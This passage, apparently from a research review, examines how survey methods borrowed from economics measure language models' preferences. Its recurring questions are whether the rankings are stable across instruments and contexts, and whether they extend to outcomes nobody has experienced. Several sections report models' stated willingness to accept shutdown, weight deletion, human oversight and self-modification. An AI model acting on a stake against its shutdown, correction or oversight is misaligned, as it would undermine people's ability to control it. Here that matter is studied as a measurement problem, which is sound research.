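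The models may also have disbelieved the offer, as a person might doubt that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because an essay won a prize. The harmful promises in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, which suggests that the models weren't ignoring the sponsor. But a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the promise. A more credible offer would be something the researchers can deliver in the same session, such as a choice of the next topic.

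People fail such tests too. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, over 90 percent of those that replied said they wouldn't accept Chinese guests. We don't conclude that the owners had no preferences, because the rest of people's lives gives us evidence that they do. For language models, the survey answers are a large part of the evidence. The study is also a reason not to predict behaviour from questionnaires, which is what developers hope to do with rankings.

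### Non-attitudes in the training data

The problem may begin in training. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these ratings are non-attitudes. In PRISM, a public dataset, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 20 percent of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

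In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased, not just noisy. But random answers could produce the same gap. Someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average 50, so if careful raters average 70, the random rater will look lenient even with no view about harm.

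Developers typically use such ratings to train a *reward model*, which gives every possible reply a single score, and then train the chat model to produce replies that score well. The scores rank all replies, including those the raters had no opinion about. A language model could therefore learn an orderly preference that none of its raters held. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that this happens, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

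## Outcomes the respondent has never encountered

A respondent may have no preference about an outcome because she has never encountered anything like it. Survey economists face this problem when they ask city households to value a seabird colony. The problem matters even more for language models, because developers want a ranking mainly to predict what a system would pursue in situations that haven't arisen yet.

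### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A respondent may have *never experienced* an outcome but still know a lot about it, like someone who has never tasted durian but has read fifty descriptions of it. An outcome may also be *barely described*, like life on a Mars base to a villager who has seen one magazine article about it. Or it may be *not yet conceivable*. Nobody in 1800 could have compared a world of antibiotic resistance with a world of computer viruses, because nobody had either concept.

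A language model has experienced almost none of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues listed. Its information about kayaking, for example, comes from thousands of written accounts. Far fewer of the outcomes are barely described in its training text, though Japanese citizenship for AIs is probably one. A model can combine what it learned about citizenship with what it learned about AI, but few people have written about how good or bad the combination would be. The same is true of events after the training text ends. A survey can't include inconceivable outcomes, because any outcome described clearly enough to ask about is conceivable, so a ranking can cover them only by extrapolation.

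A model's wide reading makes its lack of experience harder to notice. A person who has never eaten durian may say she is guessing whether she would like it, but a model can answer fluently by drawing on the reports of people who have eaten it. Its answer may then reflect their evaluation rather than its own.

### Scope tests

Economists check answers about unfamiliar goods with a *scope test*, which measures whether people value a larger benefit more than a smaller one. In an internal test, each person values both benefits. In an external test, one group values the smaller benefit and another group values the larger one, so no one can adjust one answer to fit the other.

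The best-known failure comes from a 1993 study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The averages were about $80, $78 and $88. Critics concluded that people weren't valuing the birds at all, and were perhaps paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause.

Carson and Hanemann point out that the questionnaire described the three losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Respondents who cared about the share of the population at risk would have found the three losses nearly the same. When a later survey compared losses of 1% and 10% of the population, respondents gave the larger loss a significantly higher value.

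That failure was also unusual. In a review of studies that valued two sizes of a good separately, Carson found that most detected some sensitivity to scope. The exceptions fell into a few groups:

- Surveys that asked for voluntary donations often found none.
- Some respondents didn't believe the offer, for instance because no plan could save one species without saving its neighbours, or because the small project seemed likelier to succeed than the large one.
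- Small changes in a low risk, such as a rare disease becoming slightly rarer, gave trouble everywhere, as they do in real markets.

Answers that barely change with the amount of a good can also be accurate. Carson and Hanemann note that a reader may not care whether a novel has 250 pages or 300, and that people may want little more of a good once they have some. If the value of extra units falls quickly, detecting the difference requires a large sample.

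Some critics want a stricter check, the *adding-up test*. It requires the value of a whole package to equal the value of one part plus the value of the rest to someone who already has that part. Carson and Hanemann's counterexample is a traveller who would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room if it were the only one in town. If she already had that room for free, she would pay $200 for a luxury room. Under the test, she should pay $250 for both, though she can sleep in only one.

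In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) consider it largely established that surveys can show scope effects. They add that people also violate requirements like adding up when they make choices in ordinary markets, and that economists have drawn opposite conclusions about the surveys' validity from the same scope evidence. They advise against judging a survey by any single test.

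Failing a scope test is stronger evidence against a respondent's answers than passing is in their favor. A pass shows that she wants more of the good, but an arbitrary starting price can still set the overall level of her answers, as it did in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness. A language model can pass just by identifying the larger number.

### What more information does

When respondents know an unfamiliar good only from its description, it is hard to tell them more about it without also persuading them. Icek Ajzen, Thomas Brown and Lori Rosenthal tested this in a 1996 laboratory experiment. People offered more for a public good when the text gave better arguments for it, especially if the good was relevant to them personally. When the good was not personally relevant, their offers depended more on subtle cues that put them in an altruistic or self-interested frame of mind.

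Better arguments ought to affect a considered judgement, so the first result is not a problem for surveys. The second result is a problem, because the cues carried no information about the good. Surveys of language models often describe an outcome in a single sentence and leave the model to fill in the rest. "A dying coral reef survives", for example, leaves out where the reef is and who depends on it. Researchers could add a paragraph of neutral facts and see which rankings change. To tell learning from persuasion, they would also need a second version with equally true facts but different emphasis.

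### Learning one's own preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences, but biases may keep their first choices in an unfamiliar task from revealing them. With practice and a reason to get the answer right, people come to make choices that reflect the preferences they had all along. If the hypothesis is right, odd answers from a first-time respondent are weak evidence of her preferences.

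Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, compared this hypothesis with two rivals: coherent arbitrariness, and the assumption behind the NOAA panel's guidelines that people have well-formed preferences which a single yes-or-no question can reveal. Respondents repeated a valuation exercise in a *double-bounded* format, in which those who accept the first price are offered a higher one and those who refuse are offered a lower one.

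Repeated valuations can distinguish the three views. Suppose one group is first asked to pay $40 for a reef programme, and 30 percent accept. Another group is first asked to pay $20, and those who accept are then asked to pay $40. Only 22 percent of this group accept $40. If people have settled values, there should be no eight-point gap. If they discover their values through practice, the gap should appear at first and shrink with more valuations. If the opening price sets an arbitrary level that later answers follow, the gap should persist.

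Bateman and colleagues rejected both the settled-values view and coherent arbitrariness. As people gained practice, their answers converged towards the predictions of standard theory, and the anchoring that researchers had come to regard as normal for double-bounded questions disappeared.

Convergence has more than one explanation, however. People who repeatedly answer the same kind of question learn how the questions work, for instance that a second price is coming and that it isn't a hint about the right answer. They may learn nothing about the good being valued, such as a reef, because they don't experience it between questions. They may also settle on a convenient rule and apply it consistently. Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, extended the design by varying both the information people received beforehand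 and the amount of repetition. They separate consistent values that people discover through experience from consistent values that the preceding price has shaped. This distinction matters because both kinds look orderly by the end.

A language model that answers each query without memory of earlier ones gets no practice, so every answer is a first attempt, where Plott's hypothesis predicts the most bias. Researchers could put a series of earlier questions and answers into the prompt and check whether later answers become more stable. But a model can also become consistent by copying the pattern of the earlier answers, so researchers would have to start different runs with different early answers and check whether the later answers converge.

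### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

Plott's hypothesis assumes that there is a preference to discover. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices there isn't one beforehand. Her main example is having a first child. She holds that a person can't know what it will be like for her until she does it, so she can't assign it a value on that basis. Parenthood may also change what she cares about, so that she no longer has the preferences she had when she chose.

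In Paul's view, other people's testimony doesn't show someone what parenthood would be like for her, because it describes what it was like for them. Paul concludes that any rational choice here must rest on other grounds, such as whether the person wants to find out what the new life is like.

Richard Pettigrew replied that we can treat ignorance of our own future utilities like any other ignorance. Suppose a woman's present life counts as 0, and that among people like her, 70 percent come to value parenthood at 10 and 30 percent at −5. Her expected utility from becoming a parent is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and she can decide on that basis without knowing which group she will join. Paul objects that this makes her base an intimate decision on statistics about strangers. That may be a reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that using it would be irrational.

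The reply is weaker when parenthood would change her values. If it would make her care less about her career, she has to decide whether her present or her later values should count, and statistics about other parents don't settle that. Pettigrew later proposed taking a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves, but she still has to choose the weights.

Paul's argument applies only to outcomes whose value lies in what they would be like for the chooser. Recovering 1,000 lost books is not such an outcome, and neither are most changes in the world, so a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from ranking them. The argument is stronger for outcomes that would happen to the model. Retraining that changes a model's values would be transformative in Paul's second sense, whether or not the model experiences anything, because the resulting system would rank outcomes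 differently.

Like Pettigrew's woman, a model has many reports from others about outcomes such as receiving a kayak, but no first-hand knowledge of them. She uses the reports to estimate how she would feel, but it is unclear whether a model has any corresponding fact to estimate.

### Three tests of generalisation

A ranking that predicts answers about unfamiliar outcomes would be useful even if nobody knew where the preferences came from. Its usefulness depends on what researchers left out of the data they used to fit it.

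| Left out of the fitting | What a correct prediction shows | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairs of outcomes | The ranking is consistent within its list | Mazeika and colleagues; Zhou and Ackerman; Ajayi and colleagues |
| Some outcomes, though others of their kind remain | The ranking extends to similar outcomes | Probes can provide one |
| A whole kind of outcome | The ranking extends to matters it has never covered | Apparently none |

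Held-out accuracy, the usual measure, belongs in the top row, as does the prediction test that Ajayi and colleagues ran on their ladders of graded outcomes. They fitted a curve to 80 percent of the combinations of ladder step and alternative, then used it to predict the model's choices in the rest. For a pair of choices, one that the ladder outcome won and one that it lost, the curve gave the higher probability to the win 91.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the step labels. Each step also appeared in other combinations, so the test did not include new steps.

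Linear probes are well suited to the harder tests because they can score any outcome whose description the model reads, whereas a fitted score exists only for outcomes that were included in comparisons. To test a probe on new outcomes, researchers must exclude every comparison involving those outcomes from the training data. Mazeika and colleagues trained and tested their probes on a single list of outcomes, so even a perfect result would apply only to the kinds of outcomes on that list.

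The same list could be used for a first test on new kinds of outcome. Ajayi and colleagues count 30 categories in it, such as personal finances, religion, and the legal rights of AIs. Someone could train a probe on 29 categories, test how well it predicts the model's choices in the remaining one, and repeat this for each category. People have already thought and written about all 30, so good predictions would be some evidence that the probe works on a new category, but little evidence that it works on one nobody can conceive of.

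### How an extrapolation goes wrong

Even within one kind of outcome, a ranking can fail when quantities fall outside the range of the data. Suppose a model's utility is ln N for N recovered books and 0.8 ln N + 1 for N restored paintings. Mazeika and colleagues fit logarithmic curves like these to compute exchange rates.

| N | N books | N paintings | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.84 | paintings |
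| 100 | 4.61 | 4.68 | paintings |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.53 | books |

The curves cross where 0.2 ln N = 1, at N = e⁵, or about 148. In a survey that stops at 100, paintings always rank ahead of the same number of books. Extrapolating this order to larger numbers gives the wrong ranking beyond 148. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the error, because the held-out pairs also come from the range up to 100.

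Fitting the curves is better than carrying over the order, since the exact curves would show where they cross. But small errors in the fit move the crossing a long way. If the researcher estimates the slope for paintings at 0.85 instead of 0.8, the crossing moves from 148 to about 790. At 0.9 it moves to about 22,000. These curves are hard to tell apart over the observed range. At N = 1, 10 and 100, the lines with slopes of 0.8 and 0.85 differ by a mean squared error of about 0.02, well below the limit of 0.05 that Mazeika and colleagues set for an acceptable fit.

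The logarithm is an assumption. A model might treat any number of paintings above 500 as equally good, and its answers about 100 paintings would not reveal that.

### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues' ladders vary the quality or intensity of an outcome, and the researchers set aside 92 outcomes whose key property could only grow in quantity. The ladders therefore don't test this kind of extrapolation, but they do provide something close to a scope test on language models, in both forms.

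When a model compares two steps of one ladder, both sizes of the benefit appear side by side, as in an internal test. When it compares each step with a fixed alternative in separate queries, only one size appears at a time, as in an external test. On average, models picked the better of two steps 97.3 percent of the time, but only 59.5 percent of the curves against fixed alternatives never fell as the outcome improved. The models could tell which step was better, but often failed to apply that judgement when comparing each step with something else.

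Most of the failures were local. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rose or only fell explained about 93 percent of the variation in the win rates, so a typical curve had a general trend with a dip in it. A developer could use such a curve to estimate roughly how a model responds to better versions of an outcome, but could not rely on it to predict whether a particular improvement would change the model's choice.

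The ranking of models by coherence is less trustworthy, because a flat curve has no dip and so counts as coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest share of curves without a dip (80.1 percent) but the lowest share with a statistically reliable trend (58.0 percent). Its curves were unusually flat, which may be appropriate, since a model that prefers the end of a war to any pay rise should choose the end of the war at all seven steps of a pay ladder.

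At the other extreme was a version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training. Just 10.1 percent of its curves were free of dips, and 87.4 percent had a reliable trend. Its win rates came from internal probabilities instead of counted answers, so even dips too small to show up in 20 answers would have counted against it.

Letting a model reason helped every version of GPT-5.4, but the share for the fully trained GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Among models that reasoned, 89 percent of curves about life and species had no dip, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training text contains more disagreement about personal freedom. But there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, so a few ladders that often produced dips could account for much of the difference.

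### Choosing a whole life

No respondent, human or machine, has lived two complete lives and compared them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,000 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of written life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The paper's sample story, which they left out of the experiment, is about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

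The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied income, age at death (60 to 90), year of birth, and sentences about hardship at work and good health, which gave 21,270 different pairs. They collected the human answers in the spring of 2025 and had not published them when they queried GPT-5.4, so the model couldn't have learned the results from its training text.

GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time when it answered at once and 68 percent when it reasoned first. The model has this advantage partly because its choices are less erratic. People who saw a pair again four weeks later chose the same story only 74 percent of the time. After separating such noise from real differences between people, Abdel Haq and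 colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs, or 92 percent with reasoning. The margins of error are wide, so the true figure could be 100 percent or much lower than the estimates.

A harder question is whether the model makes trade-offs at the same rates as people. The published coefficients imply that, relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life about 45 percent more than people did and the hardship sentence about 30 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning on, the model overvalued longevity by about 127 percent, a statistically significant difference, even though its choices predicted people's choices slightly better than before.

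These answers don't establish GPT-5.4's own preferences over lives. The prompt told the model that it was an adult American, and Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only that its answers carry information about what people prefer. A model has no income or spouse to weigh, and we'd expect its answers to agree closely with people's if it was predicting what people would say.

Two results fit that interpretation less well. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction, so its answers were not purely predictions of what people would choose. And when the researchers told the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes to money, risk and long life, its predictions hardly improved, though a good predictor of individuals should have used those facts. The model may instead apply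 one typical evaluation of a life, whoever it is supposed to be. That evaluation could be a summary of what people write, or it could deserve to be called the model's preference, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers could learn more by presenting the same pairs under three instructions: choose as an adult American, choose as yourself, and say which life most Americans would choose. If all three gave the same exchange rates, there would be no sign of a preference separate from the prediction. A stable difference under "choose as yourself" would be some evidence of one, though the model might be imitating an AI as it had imitated an American.

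The same ambiguity affects surveys that assign no role. If a model chooses a kayak over a parking fine, its answer may reflect what people would say. Researchers can at least compare answers about life stories with those of people who have experienced work, marriage and illness. But they have nobody with the relevant experience to survey when they ask a model whether it would rather run as a thousand copies or keep one continuous memory.

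## Whether different instruments find the same ordering

When there are no people with the relevant experience to survey, researchers can still compare a model's answers to different kinds of questions. An *instrument* is a question format together with its scoring rule. Examples include forced choices, intensity ramps and direct questions about exchange rates. If a model has a single ordering of outcomes, different instruments should all recover roughly that ordering. Psychologists call such agreement *convergent validity*, and Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a test for it in 1959. Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence of a single ordering, because the methods may share a flaw.

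### Choosing and pricing

People fail this test in a well-known way. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which pairs a *P-bet*, with a high chance of a moderate prize, and a *$-bet*, with a low chance of a high prize. Suppose the P-bet gives a 90 percent chance of $10 and the $-bet a 20 percent chance of $45, so both are worth $9 on average. A woman who is offered both bets chooses the P-bet. When she later prices each bet separately, she values the P-bet at $8 and the $-bet at $12.

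She ranks the P-bet higher when choosing and the $-bet higher when pricing. If she stood by all three answers, a trader could sell her the $-bet for $12, let her swap it for the P-bet, and buy that back for $8. She would be $4 poorer and hold neither bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people who chose the bet with the better chance of winning (the P-bet) often put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize (the $-bet). They ran three experiments, varying whether people named buying or selling prices and whether they played the bets for real. They suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward, but have no natural starting point when choosing between two bets, so the prize influences prices more than choices. They later found the same reversals among gamblers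 in a Las Vegas casino.

David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit this work as applied to economics. According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method, though James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996.

The format of a question pushes answers in a particular direction, so random mistakes alone don't explain why choices and valuations give different orderings. In the experiments of *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), most people chose the less risky of two lotteries, yet on average they valued the riskier one more highly. The same happened with payments at different delays. Noise that leaves the typical choice and the typical price in agreement could not produce this pattern by itself. Asking the same question more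 often doesn't remove the effect of its format.

### Five instruments and one list of outcomes

Studies of language models have reached different conclusions about how coherent the models' preferences are, but they also used different models, outcomes and question formats. In August 2026, Hung held the models and outcomes fixed and varied only the instrument. He put 15 outcomes to eight models through five instruments, five times each. The outcomes all concern the AI system itself, and include shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, repetitive work, and memory across conversations.

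The instruments were:

- a forced choice, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues;
- an intensity ramp with numbered levels;
- an intensity ramp with levels described in words;
- a direct question about the exchange rate between two outcomes;
- a question asking the model to predict a choice it is about to make.

Hung scored each set of answers so that a higher number meant more willingness to accept the outcome. Utilities, switch points and exchange rates have different units, so he rescaled the scores for each model and instrument to the same average and spread. He then used a statistical method called *generalisability theory* to find how much of the remaining variation came from each condition of measurement.

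Suppose there are two models, X and Y, two instruments, and two outcomes, free time and shutdown. The table shows which outcome scores higher in each of four pure patterns. Real data mix all four, and the last column gives the share of total variation that Hung attributes to each.

| Pattern | X, forced choice | X, ramp | Y, forced choice | Y, ramp | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | free time | free time | free time | free time | 17.9% |
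| Depends on the instrument | free time | shutdown | free time | shutdown | 29.7% |
| Depends on the model | free time | free time | shutdown | shutdown | 2.7% |
| Depends on the combination | free time | shutdown | shutdown | free time | 18.6% |

The remaining 31.1 percent is variation between repeats of the same measurement.

Hung's main result comes from comparing the last two patterns, which together contain all the differences between models' rankings. Differences between models that hold across instruments make up 2.7 percent of the variation. Differences that change with the instrument make up 18.6 percent, which is 87.6 percent of the two combined (before rounding). So if one instrument shows that GPT-5.6 Sol ranks shutdown lower than Kimi K3 does, another instrument may well show the opposite.

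Imprecise scores would produce some of this even if the instruments made no difference. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences behind its scores on all five instruments. The simulated share averaged 27.8 percent, was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of the studies, and never exceeded 44.2 percent. Imprecision of this kind can't account for the observed share of 87.6 percent.

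Similar instruments agreed with each other, but different types did not. Over the 15 outcomes, averaged across all eight models, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices, and the numbered and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other. Forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp, so a researcher who used two instruments of the same type would have missed the disagreement.

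### How many instruments a ranking needs

The same figures predict how far a new set of instruments would reproduce the differences between models. This *generalisability coefficient* runs from 0 to 1:

G = M / (M + T/n + R/(n × r))

M is the variance that depends on the model alone (0.0279), T is the variance that depends on the combination of model and instrument (0.1963), and R is the variance between repeats (0.3279). The number of instruments is n, and the number of repeats is r. Hung's design, with five instruments and five repeats, gives 0.348. Increasing the repeats to ten would raise this only to 0.378, while increasing the instruments to ten instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

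A study with one instrument and one repeat would score 0.051. Hung presents the published single-instrument studies as examples of this design, which is a little unfair because they ask each question many times. But even with unlimited repeats, a study with one instrument would score only about 0.12.

The results also vary by outcome:

| Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 |
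| Criticism | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.624 |
| Shutdown | 0.305 |
| Weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation | 0.000 |

Only human oversight passes 0.80, at 0.894. Hung writes that a different instrument would reproduce this result, but 0.894 describes an average over five instruments. His variance figures give about 0.63 for a single instrument with five repeats.

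A coefficient of zero means that the instruments didn't produce a consistent ordering of which models object more to having their weights deleted. It doesn't mean that models are indifferent to deletion, because the coefficient would also be zero if they all objected equally strongly, however good the instruments were. Equally strong objections probably aren't the whole explanation here, because the models did differ over deletion, but in ways that changed with the instrument.

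The 87.6 percent figure describes differences between models, but someone who asks whether Kimi K3 has an ordering wants to know how much of Kimi's own ranking is stable. The stable part includes both what all the models share (17.9 percent) and what is particular to one model (2.7 percent), while the unstable part is 29.7 plus 18.6 percent. About 70 percent of the systematic variation in a typical model's ranking therefore depends on the instrument, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments rather than 38. Any single instrument still does poorly. The shared part could also come from similar training text, so it is weaker evidence that the ordering belongs to a particular model.

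### Limits of the variance study

Hung's main analysis leaves out Claude, Llama and Hermes because they have missing scores, so the 87.6 percent covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dropping any one of these models gave a share between 78.4 and 92.5 percent, and dropping any one instrument gave a share between 81.3 and 93.4 percent.

The rescaling also removes differences in overall level, leaving only the order and relative spacing of the outcomes. The analysis therefore would not show whether one model accepted every outcome more readily than another did, or gave every outcome a higher score on one instrument.

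The verbal ramp may contain an error. Its source supplied only unfavourable wording, so Hung wrote the favourable wording himself. Both negative correlations between instruments involve this ramp, and he acknowledges that a scale pointing the wrong way could have produced them. The whole scale was probably not reversed, because correcting it would turn its 0.86 correlation with the numbered ramp into −0.86. An error in part of the wording is harder to rule out. Neither error would affect the near-zero correlation between forced choices and the numbered ramp, which doesn't involve the verbal ramp.

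Two instruments can also disagree because they measure different things. In a forced choice, a model chooses between free time and shutdown, while a ramp measures the level of each at which the model gives up points. On four of the 15 outcomes, the levels stood for a probability, a delay, a duration or a count instead of an intensity. Without those four, the share fell to 77.7 percent.

Hung's paper has not been peer-reviewed. He collected all the answers in 102 minutes, in one language and through one service. The size of the effect needs replication, preferably with a longer reply limit so that fewer models drop out.

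### Changing the task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and varied the task around it, which they call the *deployment context*. They told five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script and had to pick one of two options for it. A fifth version of the prompt contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

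In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of tests. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10 percent, and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce.

The second experiment followed Mazeika and colleagues and produced a Thurstone ranking of 50 outcomes for each context. The rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's school essays, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. In its news articles, Reddit posts and answers to the bare question, it ranked below preventing a death in any of the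 seven.

Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities. If preventing a death scores 4 in both contexts, and $1 million scores 2 in one and 1 in the other, the rate doubles. When a utility is close to zero, a small shift can change the ratio greatly, though the median is fairly robust to this. The 2.47 figure also exaggerates the effect of context because it compares the largest and smallest of five estimates, which would differ from noise alone. Between two contexts, the typical change was 1.55-fold. The main text compares the effect of context with those of paraphrasing and temperature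 only for the country rankings, so it doesn't show how much of the 2.47 would appear without a change of context.

Trhlik and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the context shifts a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects. The models may have been judging what would suit a Reddit post, much as a speechwriter who works for two politicians writes different speeches without changing her mind.

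### Why earlier robustness checks gave a different impression

Mazeika and colleagues had also tested their rankings and found them stable. They put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. They changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typos, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software engineering logs. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated utilities did not.

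These checks show that the ranking doesn't depend on superficial details of the prompt. But every version was a forced choice between two states of the world, so the checks can't show whether a ramp would produce the same order. The software logs were irrelevant text, whereas Trhlik and colleagues had the model make its choice as part of a task.

The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because a correlation over a wide-ranging list mostly reflects the large differences. If 50 outcomes are ranked from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, reversing the order within each successive group of five produces a ranking that still correlates with the original at 0.98. So a correlation of 0.96 between contexts is compatible with widespread disagreement about which of two similar outcomes is better. Trhlik and colleagues found the most reordering among outcomes about animals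 and human lives and the least among world events, which included the most extreme outcomes.

This matters for the best-known results about language models' values. A model that prefers a cure for Alzheimer's to nuclear war would still do so in a different context, but that preference isn't surprising. Comparisons between similar outcomes and exchange rates are the least stable parts of the ranking, and the claim that a model values a life in one country at ten times a life in another depends on both.

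### Ratings, choices and free writing

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared instruments that differ from one another more than two kinds of survey question do. It tested 35 *configurations*, each a particular model with particular settings, on 5,144 written situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over AI policy. Each configuration rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own response without seeing any options.

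Ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting tied ratings as half. In all 17, ratings predicted choices better than chance on each of the four collections of situations. Ten also met the study's requirements for statistical significance and number of valid answers.

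To compare the free writing with the ratings and choices, Chetvergov and colleagues converted all three into rankings of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free writing, and 0.43 between ratings and free writing. GLM-4.7 favoured stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free writing.

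The lower figures for free writing may reflect how the texts were scored rather than a difference in the values the models expressed. Separate programs decided which values each text expressed. The main one found none in nearly half of the texts, and the others often disagreed with it about individual texts. No configuration had enough scored text to meet the study's standard for claiming that its ratings, choices and writing share one profile. That claim therefore remains untested, and Chetvergov and colleagues don't count it as refuted.

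When the researchers later added each model's own written response to the prepared options, all 17 configurations with enough data strongly preferred their own. This could mean that a stable preference guided both the writing and the choice. But models may also favour text in their own style, or their responses may have been better than the prepared ones.

### No single ordering, or one measured badly

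These results could mean that a model has no single ordering and each format produces its own, or that the model has an ordering and the instruments are bad at detecting it.

If the instruments only added random noise to a true ordering, their results would converge as the questions were repeated. Hung's analysis accounts for the variation between repeats separately, and the results still differ between instruments. Anyone who defends a single ordering therefore has to argue that the instruments have consistent biases, as pricing does for gambles.

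Such biases would have to be large. If two instruments have unrelated errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the true ordering. Two instruments that each correlate with it at 0.7 would correlate with each other at about 0.5. Hung's correlation of 0.01 between forced choices and the numbered ramp would mean that at least one of them correlates with the true ordering at 0.1 or less. But with only 15 outcomes, the uncertainty around 0.01 is roughly 0.5 in either direction, so both instruments could still be moderately good.

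Biases that affect all models alike can also be corrected. If every model scores shutdown too low on ramps, researchers can estimate the error from some models and subtract it from the scores of others. This might correct for the 29.7 percent of the variation Hung reports that depends on the instrument alone, but not the 18.6 percent that depends on the combination of instrument and model.

The evidence fits a coarse ordering better than either extreme. Models separate very good outcomes from very bad ones in every context that Trhlik and colleagues tried, and their ratings and choices mostly agree in *STONIC*. Most disagreements are between outcomes of similar value. People's preference reversals also appear between bets of similar value, and nobody would expect one between $10 and $1,000. Hung's 15 outcomes all concern what happens to an AI system, so his list may lack the large differences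 in value on which instruments would agree.

Researchers could test this by using ramps and exchange-rate questions, as well as forced choices, on a list of outcomes as varied as Mazeika and colleagues'. If the instruments agreed about asteroids and kayaks but not about shutdown and memory loss, the models would have a coarse ordering that reveals little about their preferences over their own treatment. If forced choices and ramps were still unrelated over the whole list, it would be hard to argue that they measure the same thing.

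Even then, agreement between survey questions would not show which instrument to trust where the instruments differ. That requires evidence from outside the survey, such as a task in which the model must give something up when it chooses. Hung designed such an instrument but did not build it.

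## Recording a partial ordering instead of a complete one

When instruments rank two outcomes of similar value differently, the model may have no ranking of them. If so, a record of its preferences should leave the pair unranked. Economists and statisticians have several formats for recording incomplete preferences, but not all of them preserve which pairs are unranked.

### Three rankings that fit the same judgements

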